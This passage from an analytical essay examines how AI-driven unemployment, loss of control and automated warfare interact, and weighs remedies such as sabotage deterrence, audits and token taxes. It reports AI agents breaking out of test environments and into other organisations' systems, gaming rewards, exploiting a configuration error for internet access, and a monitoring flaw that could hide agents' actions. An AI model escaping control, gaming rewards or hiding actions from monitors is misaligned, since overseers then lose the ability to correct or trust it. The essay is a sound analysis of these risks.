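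Rivalry and misaligned AI make each other worse in this story. The race keeps Agent-4 running, and its successor then speeds up the race. Unemployment, however, plays almost no part in the disaster. By October 2027 AI does a quarter of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, but unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point in a year. More people lose their jobs in 2028, but by then tax revenue is soaring, the government is generous, and new factories offer displaced workers enormous salaries.

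In an alternative ending, job loss helps to prevent the disaster, which is closer to offsetting a risk than to compounding it. A leaked memo about Agent-4 causes a public backlash, partly because people are afraid for their jobs. Under this pressure, and because its members are worried themselves, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. The two endings differ by two of the ten votes.

The government in Kokotajlo and colleagues' story is also the opposite of the overloaded one that Bales describes. It has plenty of money and, after 2027, very few obvious emergencies, but it lacks people who understand the AI. At OpenBrain, about ten experienced alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, oversee a system running as 300,000 copies. Earlier, the company sidelines or dismisses staff who sympathise with AI safety, for fear that they will leak secrets. It can manage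 without them because AI does so much of the work. This is the one place in the story where automating jobs clearly makes a loss of control more likely, and it involves a few employees rather than millions.

### Why a detailed story feels likely

Suppose that each of the six links in the table for "AI 2027" has an 80% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. These figures are invented, and probably generous. The chance that all six hold is

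0.8⁶ = 0.26.

Each added detail can only reduce this number, yet details often make a story easier to believe. In an experiment reported by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1983, one group of professional forecasters estimated how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, although both events together can't be more likely than one of them.

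Eli Lifland, who co-wrote "AI 2027", told Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety, that vaguer claims are more likely to be true but that specific ones give people something to disagree with. The story had to give the AI particular goals, for example, and he recalled the chance of those exact goals as perhaps 10% or 20%. He also thought a scenario would feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. The team wrote two endings partly because they feared that a single one would make them look too confident.

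Leaving out unlikely events does not solve the problem. Lifland's example is a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include it. But over two years, the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − 0.97²⁴ = 0.52.

A realistic story therefore needs some surprises, even though each particular surprise will probably turn out to be wrong.

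A reader who had never thought of a way that rivalry could lead to a loss of control may be right to worry more after reading "AI 2027". The story's ending could also come about in many other ways. If ten stories each had a 1% chance of happening, and no two could both happen, the chance of one of them happening would be 10%. So the low probability of one story doesn't justify dismissing the danger, but it is a good reason not to treat the story as evidence that the links it describes are strong.

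### Forecasts of one risk given another

Conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens, would be more useful than either scenario for judging whether the risks compound. Most well-known forecasts treat the risks separately. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record of prediction) estimated the chance of a catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Their median estimates were about 2% for one caused by AI and 4% for one caused by nuclear weapons.

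These two forecasts are consistent with almost any relationship between AI and nuclear catastrophes. If the two never happened together, the chance of an AI catastrophe given a nuclear one would be zero. If they were independent, it would be 2%. If every AI catastrophe came with a nuclear one, it would be 2/4, or 50%.

The same institute has tried asking conditional questions. In *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin and colleagues asked forecasters how much particular events in the next few years would change their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. This is the right kind of question, but they were mainly looking for early signs of danger from AI, and did not test whether unemployment makes war more likely or whether war makes a loss of control more likely.

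Researchers could ask forecasters how likely a war between great powers is by 2035 if unemployment in rich countries passes 15%, and how likely it is if unemployment doesn't. A difference between the answers would not prove that unemployment leads to war, because forecasters might expect very capable AI to cause both. Researchers would have to ask them to compare two futures in which AI is equally capable but unemployment differs.

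## When one risk reduces another

In one ending of "AI 2027", people's fear of losing their jobs helps slow a dangerous race. Most arguments that AI risks compound leave out such effects, although some of these effects have better historical support than the harmful links do.

Bales sets aside cases where one risk reduces another because he is studying how things could go badly wrong. His footnotes mention that an accident might lead to better regulation, and that governments might become more capable by building AI into their own institutions. A polycrisis might also make people more wary of an AI takeover, though he doubts this would make up for the damage to society's ability to respond.

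Leaving such effects out would distort an estimate of total risk. Suppose that society can expect 100 units of harm from AI if no early accident happens. If one does happen, there is a 60% chance that people learn from it, which cuts later harm to 40 units, and a 40% chance that they ignore it while it weakens their institutions, which raises later harm to 130. The average is

0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 130 = 76.

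Someone who studied only the ignored accidents would conclude that accidents increase later harm by 30%, even though on average they reduce it by 24%. These numbers are invented, and accidents would increase later harm on average if an ignored accident led to more than 190 units of harm. Bales acknowledges that a full assessment would have to weigh AI's benefits too.

### War as an employer

Wars can reduce unemployment by giving people jobs, as the Second World War did in the United States. The number of unemployed people fell by about 7.5 million between 1940 and 1944, while the armed forces grew by about 11 million, so most of the fall was not an ordinary economic recovery. The economist Robert Higgs argued in *Wartime Prosperity?* (1992) that the draft had ended unemployment by taking so many people out of the civilian workforce.

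The usual figures also exaggerate the fall, because they count people on government work-relief schemes as unemployed. In a 1976 paper, the economist Michael Darby counted them as employed and found that unemployment in 1940 was about 9.5% instead of almost 15%.

More than 10 million people left the armed forces in the two years after the war, and unemployment stayed at about 4%. Employers wanted their labour, and the government paid for many of them to go to college. If AI could already do most civilian jobs, demobilised soldiers would find far less work, so a war would only postpone their unemployment.

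Drones have not yet removed the need for labour in wartime. Russia has used them in enormous numbers against Ukraine, yet its unemployment rate was just over 2% in 2025, partly because the army and arms factories had taken so many workers. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that an attack-drone factory in Tatarstan was so short of staff that it recruited young women from Africa.

A war fought mainly by machines that other machines had built would do less to reduce unemployment. In the earlier example of US public finances, AI put 16 million people out of work and defence spending rose by $170 billion a year. If every $200,000 of that spending supported one job, it would employ 850,000 people, or about 5% of those who needed work. Employing all of them would cost $3.2 trillion a year, nearly four times the present defence budget. More automation would raise the cost per job, so the same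 spending would employ even fewer people.

### Armies that are short of people

A shortage of people can push an army to automate. Mass unemployment might therefore slow military automation by making soldiers easier to recruit, the opposite of what the compounding argument would suggest.

Ukraine is the clearest case of such a shortage. In April 2024 it lowered the minimum draft age for men from 27 to 25. In January 2026 its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told parliament that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for 2 million men who had avoided the draft. Ukrainian units have used machines for work in which they would otherwise lose infantry. In December 2024 one brigade attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi using only ground robots and aerial drones. In July 2025 another brigade said it had captured Russian soldiers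 without sending any infantry.

The same thing can happen in peacetime. South Korea's armed forces shrank by about a fifth in six years, to around 450,000 in 2025, mainly because there were fewer young men to conscript. The government plans to rely more on unmanned systems. Acemoglu and Restrepo found a similar pattern in industry, where countries whose populations were ageing faster adopted more robots (*Demographics and Automation*, 2022).

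Unemployment helps armies recruit. In the 2009 fiscal year, when US unemployment was approaching 10%, all branches of the armed forces met their recruiting targets in the same year for the first time since the draft ended in 1973. In 2022, with unemployment below 4%, the Army signed up about 45,000 people and missed its target by 15,000.

The effect is modest, however. American studies have typically found that a 10% rise in the unemployment rate, such as from 4% to 4.4%, brings in a few percent more well-qualified recruits. If the figure is 3%, a doubling of unemployment in 2022 would have given the Army

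45,000 × 2^0.3 ≈ 55,000 recruits,

which is still 5,000 short. The Army also met its 2025 target of 61,000 four months early, when unemployment was only slightly higher than in 2022. Better pay and courses that helped applicants to pass the entrance tests probably mattered more.

Armies with plenty of recruits also automate. Russia attracts soldiers with large bonuses and still builds drones as fast as it can. In August 2025, nearly 19% of Chinese people aged 16 to 24 who were not students were unemployed, yet the Chinese military was still developing autonomous weapons. A general who believes that drones fight better than soldiers will want drones however many people volunteer. The people AI puts out of work may also not be the recruits armies need. Armies are usually short of infantry, whereas the young people AI has hurt most include programmers. If armies could hire more of those programmers,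 they might automate faster.

A larger human army might also protect democracy, since soldiers can refuse to take part in a coup. But a soldier with no other job prospects would have more to lose by refusing.

### Resistance to automation

People who fear for their jobs can slow the spread of AI, and this could reduce the risks of loss of control and automated warfare. An employer that keeps its staff still has people who can check the machines or take over from them. The American dockworkers who won limits on port machinery in early 2025 were trying to protect their wages, but ports that still employ them would also be easier to run if the software failed.

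| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Video-game actors, United States, 2025 | After a strike of nearly a year, companies agreed to get performers' consent before making digital copies of them |
| Commonwealth Bank, Australia, 2025 | The bank cut 45 call-centre jobs after introducing an AI voice system, then reversed the decision when the union challenged it |
| Therapists, Illinois, 2025 | The state banned AI from providing therapy, partly to protect therapists' jobs |
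| Managers' use of AI, California, 2025 | The governor vetoed a bill that would have restricted employers' use of AI to discipline or dismiss workers |
| Driverless taxis, New York, 2026 | The governor withdrew a plan to allow them outside New York City, after opposition that included taxi drivers |

The bank's case shows most directly how resistance can improve oversight. Managers said the AI system was reducing the number of calls, but the union argued that calls were increasing and that the bank was asking staff to work overtime. The bank then admitted that it had not properly assessed whether it needed the jobs. Workers without a union, or workers the bank had already dismissed, could not have forced it to check.

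Communities have also refused data centres, though usually for reasons other than jobs. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large project after residents objected to the water and electricity it would use. The developer continued the project outside the city with a design that needed less water. Refusals like this can delay AI companies' access to the computing power they want, though a company can often build elsewhere.

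This resistance is a seriously limited defence against losing control of AI. It is strongest in occupations with unions or professional licences, such as dock work and therapy, but the most dangerous systems are in AI laboratories and armed forces, where protests by taxi drivers have very little effect. A country could protect many civilian jobs while automating its army and letting its AI companies rapidly develop more powerful systems.

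### What the incidents of 2026 changed

Accidents with AI can make later accidents less likely if they persuade people to act. The best recent test of this came after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in the summer of 2026. Companies and governments had already introduced some of the measures that people later connected with those incidents, so it is easy to overstate the incidents' effect.

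ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, for example, presents the transfer of 150 Anthropic engineers to security work as a response to the incidents. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the security drive to early April and says that most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. In February, Anthropic had discarded three days of training after a model learned to game its rewards. In April, it imposed a freeze of about a month on changes to its training environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which models learn. It found problems in more than 10% of those in use.

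The main state laws came earlier too. California passed one in 2025 that requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. In June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

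After the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters until it could secure each kind of work. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI would have had some reason to slow down even without the attack, because it had also found early signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its safety rules.

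Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking skills and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. It was the second of the leading AI companies to reveal a pause in training (Nolan, 2026). By the end of August, Anthropic had resumed most of this work with new safeguards, including a monitor that blocks escape attempts and alerts a person.

On 20 September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company resumed training on 1 October after barring internet access and having teams of AI agents try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according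 to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| Measure | Connection with the incidents | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's freeze on training environments | Earlier (April) | Lasted about a month and led to a stricter review process |
| California and New York laws | Earlier (2025) | California's is in force, and New York's starts in January 2027 |
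| Anthropic's summer pauses | Caused by them | Mostly over by 31 August, with new monitoring |
| OpenAI's two-week pause | Partly caused by them | Over, with new monitoring and isolation |
| OpenAI's September pause | Caused by a later incident | Over on 1 October, with internet access barred |
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Largely prompted by them | At work by November |
| White House accord | Followed public concern about them | First deadlines at the end of December |

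The pauses were short, but some of the safeguards outlasted them. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored, so the company will be tempted to cut back if a rival spends less on monitoring. Outsiders also have trouble judging how well the safeguards work. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported flaws they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have allowed agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws that affected its safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

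### From pauses to promises

In September, Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): the Hugging Face attack and the growing use of AI to build better AI. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first of these. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI promised to do the same, while Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

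By November the evaluators had started work at Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a federal law, including limits on how far AI could improve itself without people. Amodei still considered a complete pause impossible and undesirable. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objected that Anthropic's standards remained far too low and that its effort to lead the industry encouraged others to race.

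There is also a commercial reason for caution about these promises. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing for a possible sale of shares to the public. A reputation for safety could help that sale. But the promise also carries a financial risk, because outside evaluators could discover things that would lower the share price.

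Governments were less willing to slow down. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump responded that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The one-page White House accord of 29 September fits this attitude. The companies that signed it promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a review by board members, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement.

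The administration returned to it on 3 December, when officials met the companies, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to hire an auditor by 31 December and to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027. These deadlines make it easier to notice if the companies break their promises, but they do not create a penalty for doing so.

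### When a warning leads to correction

A warning can help only if somebody notices it. Anthropic missed its earliest incident, in April, for about three months. It began checking its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure, according to a letter to Anthropic published by the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic member of Congress. OpenAI's disclosure therefore led Anthropic to find its own accidents. Without it, Anthropic might have continued the same tests for months.

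People also have to identify a cause that they can fix. Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments, which reward a model for cheating, had contributed to its incidents, so it deliberately trained a model on 80 such environments. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. Neither the same model without that training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved nearly as badly. The company now has something specific to correct, though the result does not prove that flawed environments caused the real break-ins. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

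Organisations often ignore a warning that has a convenient explanation. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, many people blamed the pilots or the airline's maintenance. That December, US regulators estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the fault, but they let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on its software. A second plane crashed in Ethiopia just over four months after the first, bringing the death toll to 346. Within days, regulators around the world had grounded the aircraft.

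AI companies could explain away an escape as the result of a badly configured test, which was partly true of Anthropic's. Amodei instead argued that every leading company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. A government at war would find it much harder to be so open. The Pentagon has kept its investigation of the Minab strike secret, so other armies can't learn from it.

Correction is also quicker when somebody has already written a proposal. In 1962, Americans learned that the drug thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad. A bill to tighten drug regulation was already before Congress, and a stronger version became law that October. American lawmakers now have proposals such as the AI Kill Switch Act, publicised by Rep. Lieu's office, but Trump prefers voluntary promises, and a president can block a prepared bill as easily as a new one.

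Job loss and the gradual loss of control may give people much less to react to than a break-in does. When a firm leaves a junior post unfilled or a bank manager stops questioning the loan software, neither change makes the news. Researchers can later find the pattern in payroll records or audits, but by then many organisations may depend on the new arrangement.

A clear warning helps only if people can finish responding before the next failure. OpenAI's September incident came about ten weeks after the Hugging Face attack. It seems to have done far less damage, and OpenAI stopped it quickly, which suggests the response to the first attack had partly worked. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over much of the internet. If he is right about the timing, evaluators and new safeguards might be in place soon enough,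 but a law that took two years to pass would not.

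## Remedies that lower one risk and raise another

If the three risks are linked, even a timely policy that makes one less likely may make another more likely. For example, a government that bans armed robots may protect its citizens from a coup but make its border harder to defend.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments threaten to sabotage rivals' dangerous attempts to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that built superintelligence first could use it to dominate its rivals, or could lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project, and a government that expected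 this would have less reason to start. The sabotage would begin covertly and escalate to open cyberattacks, with the bombing of data centres as a last resort.

*Refining MAIM* (2025) contains the most detailed objections. It was published by MIRI, a research institute that would rather stop advanced AI much earlier, by restricting chips and large data centres. Hendrycks has suggested that rivals should act when thousands of AI systems start researching better AI without people. But companies automate their research a little at a time, so there may be no obvious moment when this starts. Inspections would help, but MAIM relies on threats to obtain inspections, and governments can't make good threats until they know what inspectors would find.

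AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a rival starts a dangerous project in one year out of 20. Spies notice it 90% of the time, but they also raise a false alarm in 10% of the other years. The chance that an alarm is genuine is

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.32.

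A government that attacked after every alarm would hit a harmless project about two-thirds of the time.

Sabotage may also delay a project without stopping it. According to MIRI, the computer worm Stuxnet probably affected 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. If the threat of delay did not deter a rival, governments would have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would bring them much closer to war.

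Iran has already shown that data centres are vulnerable. In March 2026 its drones hit three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Futurism's *Iran Is Bombing Data Centers in Retaliation*. Amazon data centres in both countries were still offline in September (Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026)). But Amazon advised its customers to move their work to other regions, and a government with spare chips could move its work too. The strikes also took place during a war, so they don't show whether similar strikes in peacetime would start a war.

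In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself. They argue that governments will spy on and sabotage one another anyway, and that an agreed set of escalating responses would make this less chaotic. They expect AI to need months or years to improve itself into a superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. They also argue that vague red lines can work, since no country has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid even though nobody knows exactly what response it would bring. That comparison is weak, because everyone would notice a blackout but a training run can stay secret. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, another critic, Wildeford, points out that victims may be unable to tell who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the fear of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody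 can identify the saboteur.

The threat of sabotage might not deter a victim from hitting back at the wrong country. If governments expected sabotage, an escaped AI agent that broke into a foreign data centre would look like the start of an attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that deterrence by sabotage is stable only if each side can see and damage the other's projects. If companies protected their AI well enough to keep out hackers, missiles would be the only means of sabotage left, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* considers dangerously unstable. Security that prevents the theft of AI could therefore make a military strike more likely.

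Researchers at RAND have suggested a less threatening approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making AI infrastructure more resilient so that conflict is less attractive. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Backup power and secure networks would also help against an escaped agent. But resilience would do little to reassure a country that thought a rival was about to gain permanent control over it.

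### One project instead of many

Merging AI companies into a single project would remove the pressure to release a system before a competitor does. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended an AI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

An American project would end the race inside America but could make the international one worse. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to see it as a bid for domination and respond with hostile measures. In the 2013 race model, if nobody knows how capable anyone is, the chance of disaster is 20% for five companies that only slightly mind losing (an enmity of 0.25) and 50% for two governments that think defeat is as bad as disaster.

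The Manhattan Project itself is not an encouraging precedent. Its scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany was nowhere near building one, yet the work continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave for reasons of conscience. Soviet spies stole many of the project's secrets, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

A single project would also give a few people enormous power. If its leaders tried to seize control of the country, no competitor would have an AI capable of exposing or resisting them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* instead recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and giving many parties access to the best AI. This would make a dictatorship harder to establish, but leave more developers who could cut corners on safety.

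An international project might avoid provoking a rival, if the rival joined. In 1946 the United States proposed a similar arrangement, the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because the Americans would have kept their bombs until the controls were working. The leader in AI would also have to decide when to give up its lead. CERN, the European physics laboratory that people often suggest as a model, has had an easier task because it does no military research.

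### AI that does what it is told

Researchers usually try to prevent accidents by making AI follow people's intentions more reliably. The philosophers Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or Misuse?* (2025) that this can increase the danger from people with bad intentions. A president planning a coup might hesitate if he thought his AI could disobey him or seize power for itself. Making the AI perfectly obedient would remove that worry.

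They don't conclude that alignment is a mistake, because misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe. They think many current alignment methods plausibly make misuse worse, though some methods could in principle reduce one danger without increasing the other. They therefore recommend making AI harder to tamper with, limiting what it can do even if its goals are bad, and above all governing its use well. Their case rests mainly on how the methods work, since nobody has yet used AI to carry out a coup.

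Another option is to build AI that refuses some orders. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, tells it not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. The constitution compares such a refusal to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. If these refusals worked, they could restore part of the protection that would be lost if armies replaced soldiers with machines.

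A government may see a model that refuses orders as unreliable, as the US Defense Department did with Claude. A model that decides for itself which orders are legitimate is also harder to correct if its judgement is poor. One compromise is to require several people to approve the most dangerous actions. American nuclear missile crews already need more than one officer to launch. That rule restrains the officers but not the president, who can order a launch alone, so a similar rule for AI would have to cover leaders as well.

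More reliable AI could also cost more jobs, because many employers still need people to catch its mistakes.

### Slowing automation in one country

A country that slowed automation would give workers time to adjust and retain people who could check the machines. Critics usually object that the country's rivals would overtake it.

Some evidence for this comes from companies. In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo found that French manufacturers that bought robots between 2010 and 2015 took on more workers at the expense of their competitors, and that employment across their industries fell. Something similar might happen between countries. If France had taxed robots heavily and Germany had not, French factories could have lost jobs to German ones without any French firm buying a robot.

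The argument applies much less to work that customers can't buy from abroad. New York's taxi drivers don't compete with driverless taxis in Shanghai. A government could also protect such jobs without slowing its army's use of AI, although it would give up some of the savings from automation. Protecting jobs in software and manufacturing would probably cost much more, because foreign competitors can take over those markets quickly.

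### Keeping people in the decision to use force

Requiring a person to decide on each attack would give someone a chance to stop an exchange of fire between machines. It would also make it harder for an escaped AI to use an army's weapons, and it would preserve soldiers' power to refuse orders.

The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, and require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. But Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that states haven't agreed on specific limits for these weapons. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Any one of its 128 parties can block a decision.

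The parties' review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026, after hours of argument over a few words (InfoCom). The parties gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (Khaama Press, *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*). A month earlier, 163 states had voted in a UN General Assembly committee to support negotiations on an instrument.

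The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called it a missed opportunity. The ICRC also argued that rules had become more urgent because AI systems had proved able to act beyond the control of their developers or users, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026).

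Some observers suggest that supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons should leave the consensus process. Campaigners against landmines did so in the 1990s, and most of the world's countries joined the resulting ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons might likewise bind the countries least likely to start a war between great powers, and lose members when the danger of war rose.

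The ICRC's proposed treaty rules would protect people on the battlefield but might not prevent a flash war. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. Its weapons chief, Laurent Gisel, accepts that ships need missile defences that crews oversee without approving each shot, according to Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. An autonomous drone that dives on an enemy radar targets a machine, but destroying the radar could still bring retaliation. Preventing escalation would require strict limits on any autonomous attack against another country's forces, even when no person is the target.

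Checking compliance would be difficult. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a Cold War treaty used neutron measurements to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable measurement exists for AI. A drone that requires permission and one that doesn't may differ by only a few lines of code, which an army could change after the inspectors left.

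Requiring human approval also has a military disadvantage, because a drone that needs approval at the moment of attack can't strike if the enemy jams its radio. A rule that let a pilot choose the target beforehand would avoid much of this problem and be easier for armies to accept, but it would leave less chance to stop an attack if the target turned out to be a school bus.

### Taxing AI to support people without work

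*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a tax on tokens, the small units of text that language models process and companies charge for. An AI company would owe the government a percentage of its token sales, and the cloud company that runs the model would count the tokens and report the tax due. The government would collect the tax where people use the AI, so a country without AI companies could still raise money from it.

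If a government spent the revenue from a token tax on income support, the tax would mainly reduce the hardship that job loss causes and do less to prevent the job loss itself. Irwin and colleagues argue that taxes on automation can remove a company's financial reason to choose AI over workers, but they would tax only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would be a business customer, so it would pay no token tax on the AI.

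The exemption also limits how much the tax could raise. A 10% tax would cover the $320 billion a year of income support in the earlier US example only if consumers bought $3.2 trillion of AI services a year, about a tenth of the size of the US economy. Cheaper tokens would reduce the revenue unless people used many more of them, and people who ran a model on their own computers might avoid the tax. Irwin and colleagues present the tax as a subject for research and acknowledge that it might discourage innovation and that countries with leading AI companies might block it. There is no evidence yet from any country on whether it would work.

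Income support would keep people out of poverty, but their dependence on it could make them easier to control. In *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011), Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito studied a cash programme for poor households in Uruguay. Households that received the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government than similar households that didn't. They may have liked a good policy, but a dictator could exploit such gratitude or threaten to stop the payments.

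In a democracy, payments can also give people a reason to organise. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the US public pension system, helped make older Americans an unusually active political group. Most of them no longer work, yet politicians are afraid to cut their pensions. This is good evidence that people can have power without being economically necessary, as long as they can vote and their votes count.

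Alaska is a more direct test. Since 1982 it has paid nearly every resident an annual dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on government. But in 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Two years later Walker abandoned his re-election campaign and was succeeded by a candidate who had promised larger payments, but legislators did not return to the old formula. Alaskans could punish a politician for cutting the dividend, but they could not guarantee that it would be protected.

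### Outside audits

Outside auditors could replace some of the scrutiny that a company loses when it dismisses staff. They could also reduce the pressure to cut corners, because a careful company would have better evidence that its rivals were being careful too. Nobody has yet shown that audits prevent AI systems from escaping control. Research in other industries suggests that how well audits work depends on who pays the auditor.

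In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. The auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. The companies in the White House accord hire their own auditors, which is closer to the system that produced the false reports.

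An AI's hidden goals are harder to measure than pollution, so even an honest auditor might miss the danger. International audits also carry a military risk, because an inspector who learns how close a country is to building a powerful AI also learns which data centre a rival would want to bomb. In the 1990s, the United States used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to gather its own intelligence, which gave Iraq another reason to resist them. Inspectors could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a project had broken the rules, but their governments would still want to know more.

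### Limits on automating police and armies

Keeping people in the police and army would preserve the chance that they refuse an illegal order. It would also leave fewer armed machines for an escaped AI to take over. It would protect some jobs, but the United States has only about 2 million police officers and active-duty soldiers, so the effect on mass unemployment would be small.

The case for limiting armed robots is strongest for forces that operate at home, because a limit on police robots doesn't weaken a country against a foreign army. In November 2022 San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to let the police use robots to kill in emergencies, but reversed its decision a week later after protests. Banning this use of robots could lead to more police deaths. In 2016 police in Dallas used a robot carrying explosives to kill a gunman who had already fatally shot five officers.

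Banning armed robots would not be enough. Chinese police agencies hired fewer officers after buying facial-recognition technology, so the law would also have to limit surveillance or require a minimum number of people in important roles. A leader who controlled the legislature could repeal such a law, so it would work best if the courts and the armed forces were also prepared to enforce it.

How much an army loses by limiting automation depends mostly on what its rivals do. Ukraine could hardly give up its ground robots while it is short of infantry and Russia keeps building drones. A country could still automate its border defences and keep human soldiers at its barracks, ministries and broadcasting stations, which coup plotters usually try to seize.

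### The remedies compared

The table gives the likely direction of each effect but not its size. "Unknown" means there are good arguments on both sides or too little evidence to judge.

| Remedy | Mass unemployment | Loss of control | Automated warfare | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats to sabotage rivals' AI | Unknown | Unknown | Harm | A war could begin over a false alarm |
| A single national AI project | Unknown | Unknown | Harm | A few people gain enormous power |
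| A single international AI project | Unknown | Help | Help | A few people gain enormous power, and rivals may never agree |
| AI that obeys its operators more reliably | Harm | Help | Unknown | A coup becomes easier |
| Slower automation in one country | Unknown | Help | Unknown | Foreign competitors may take jobs and income |
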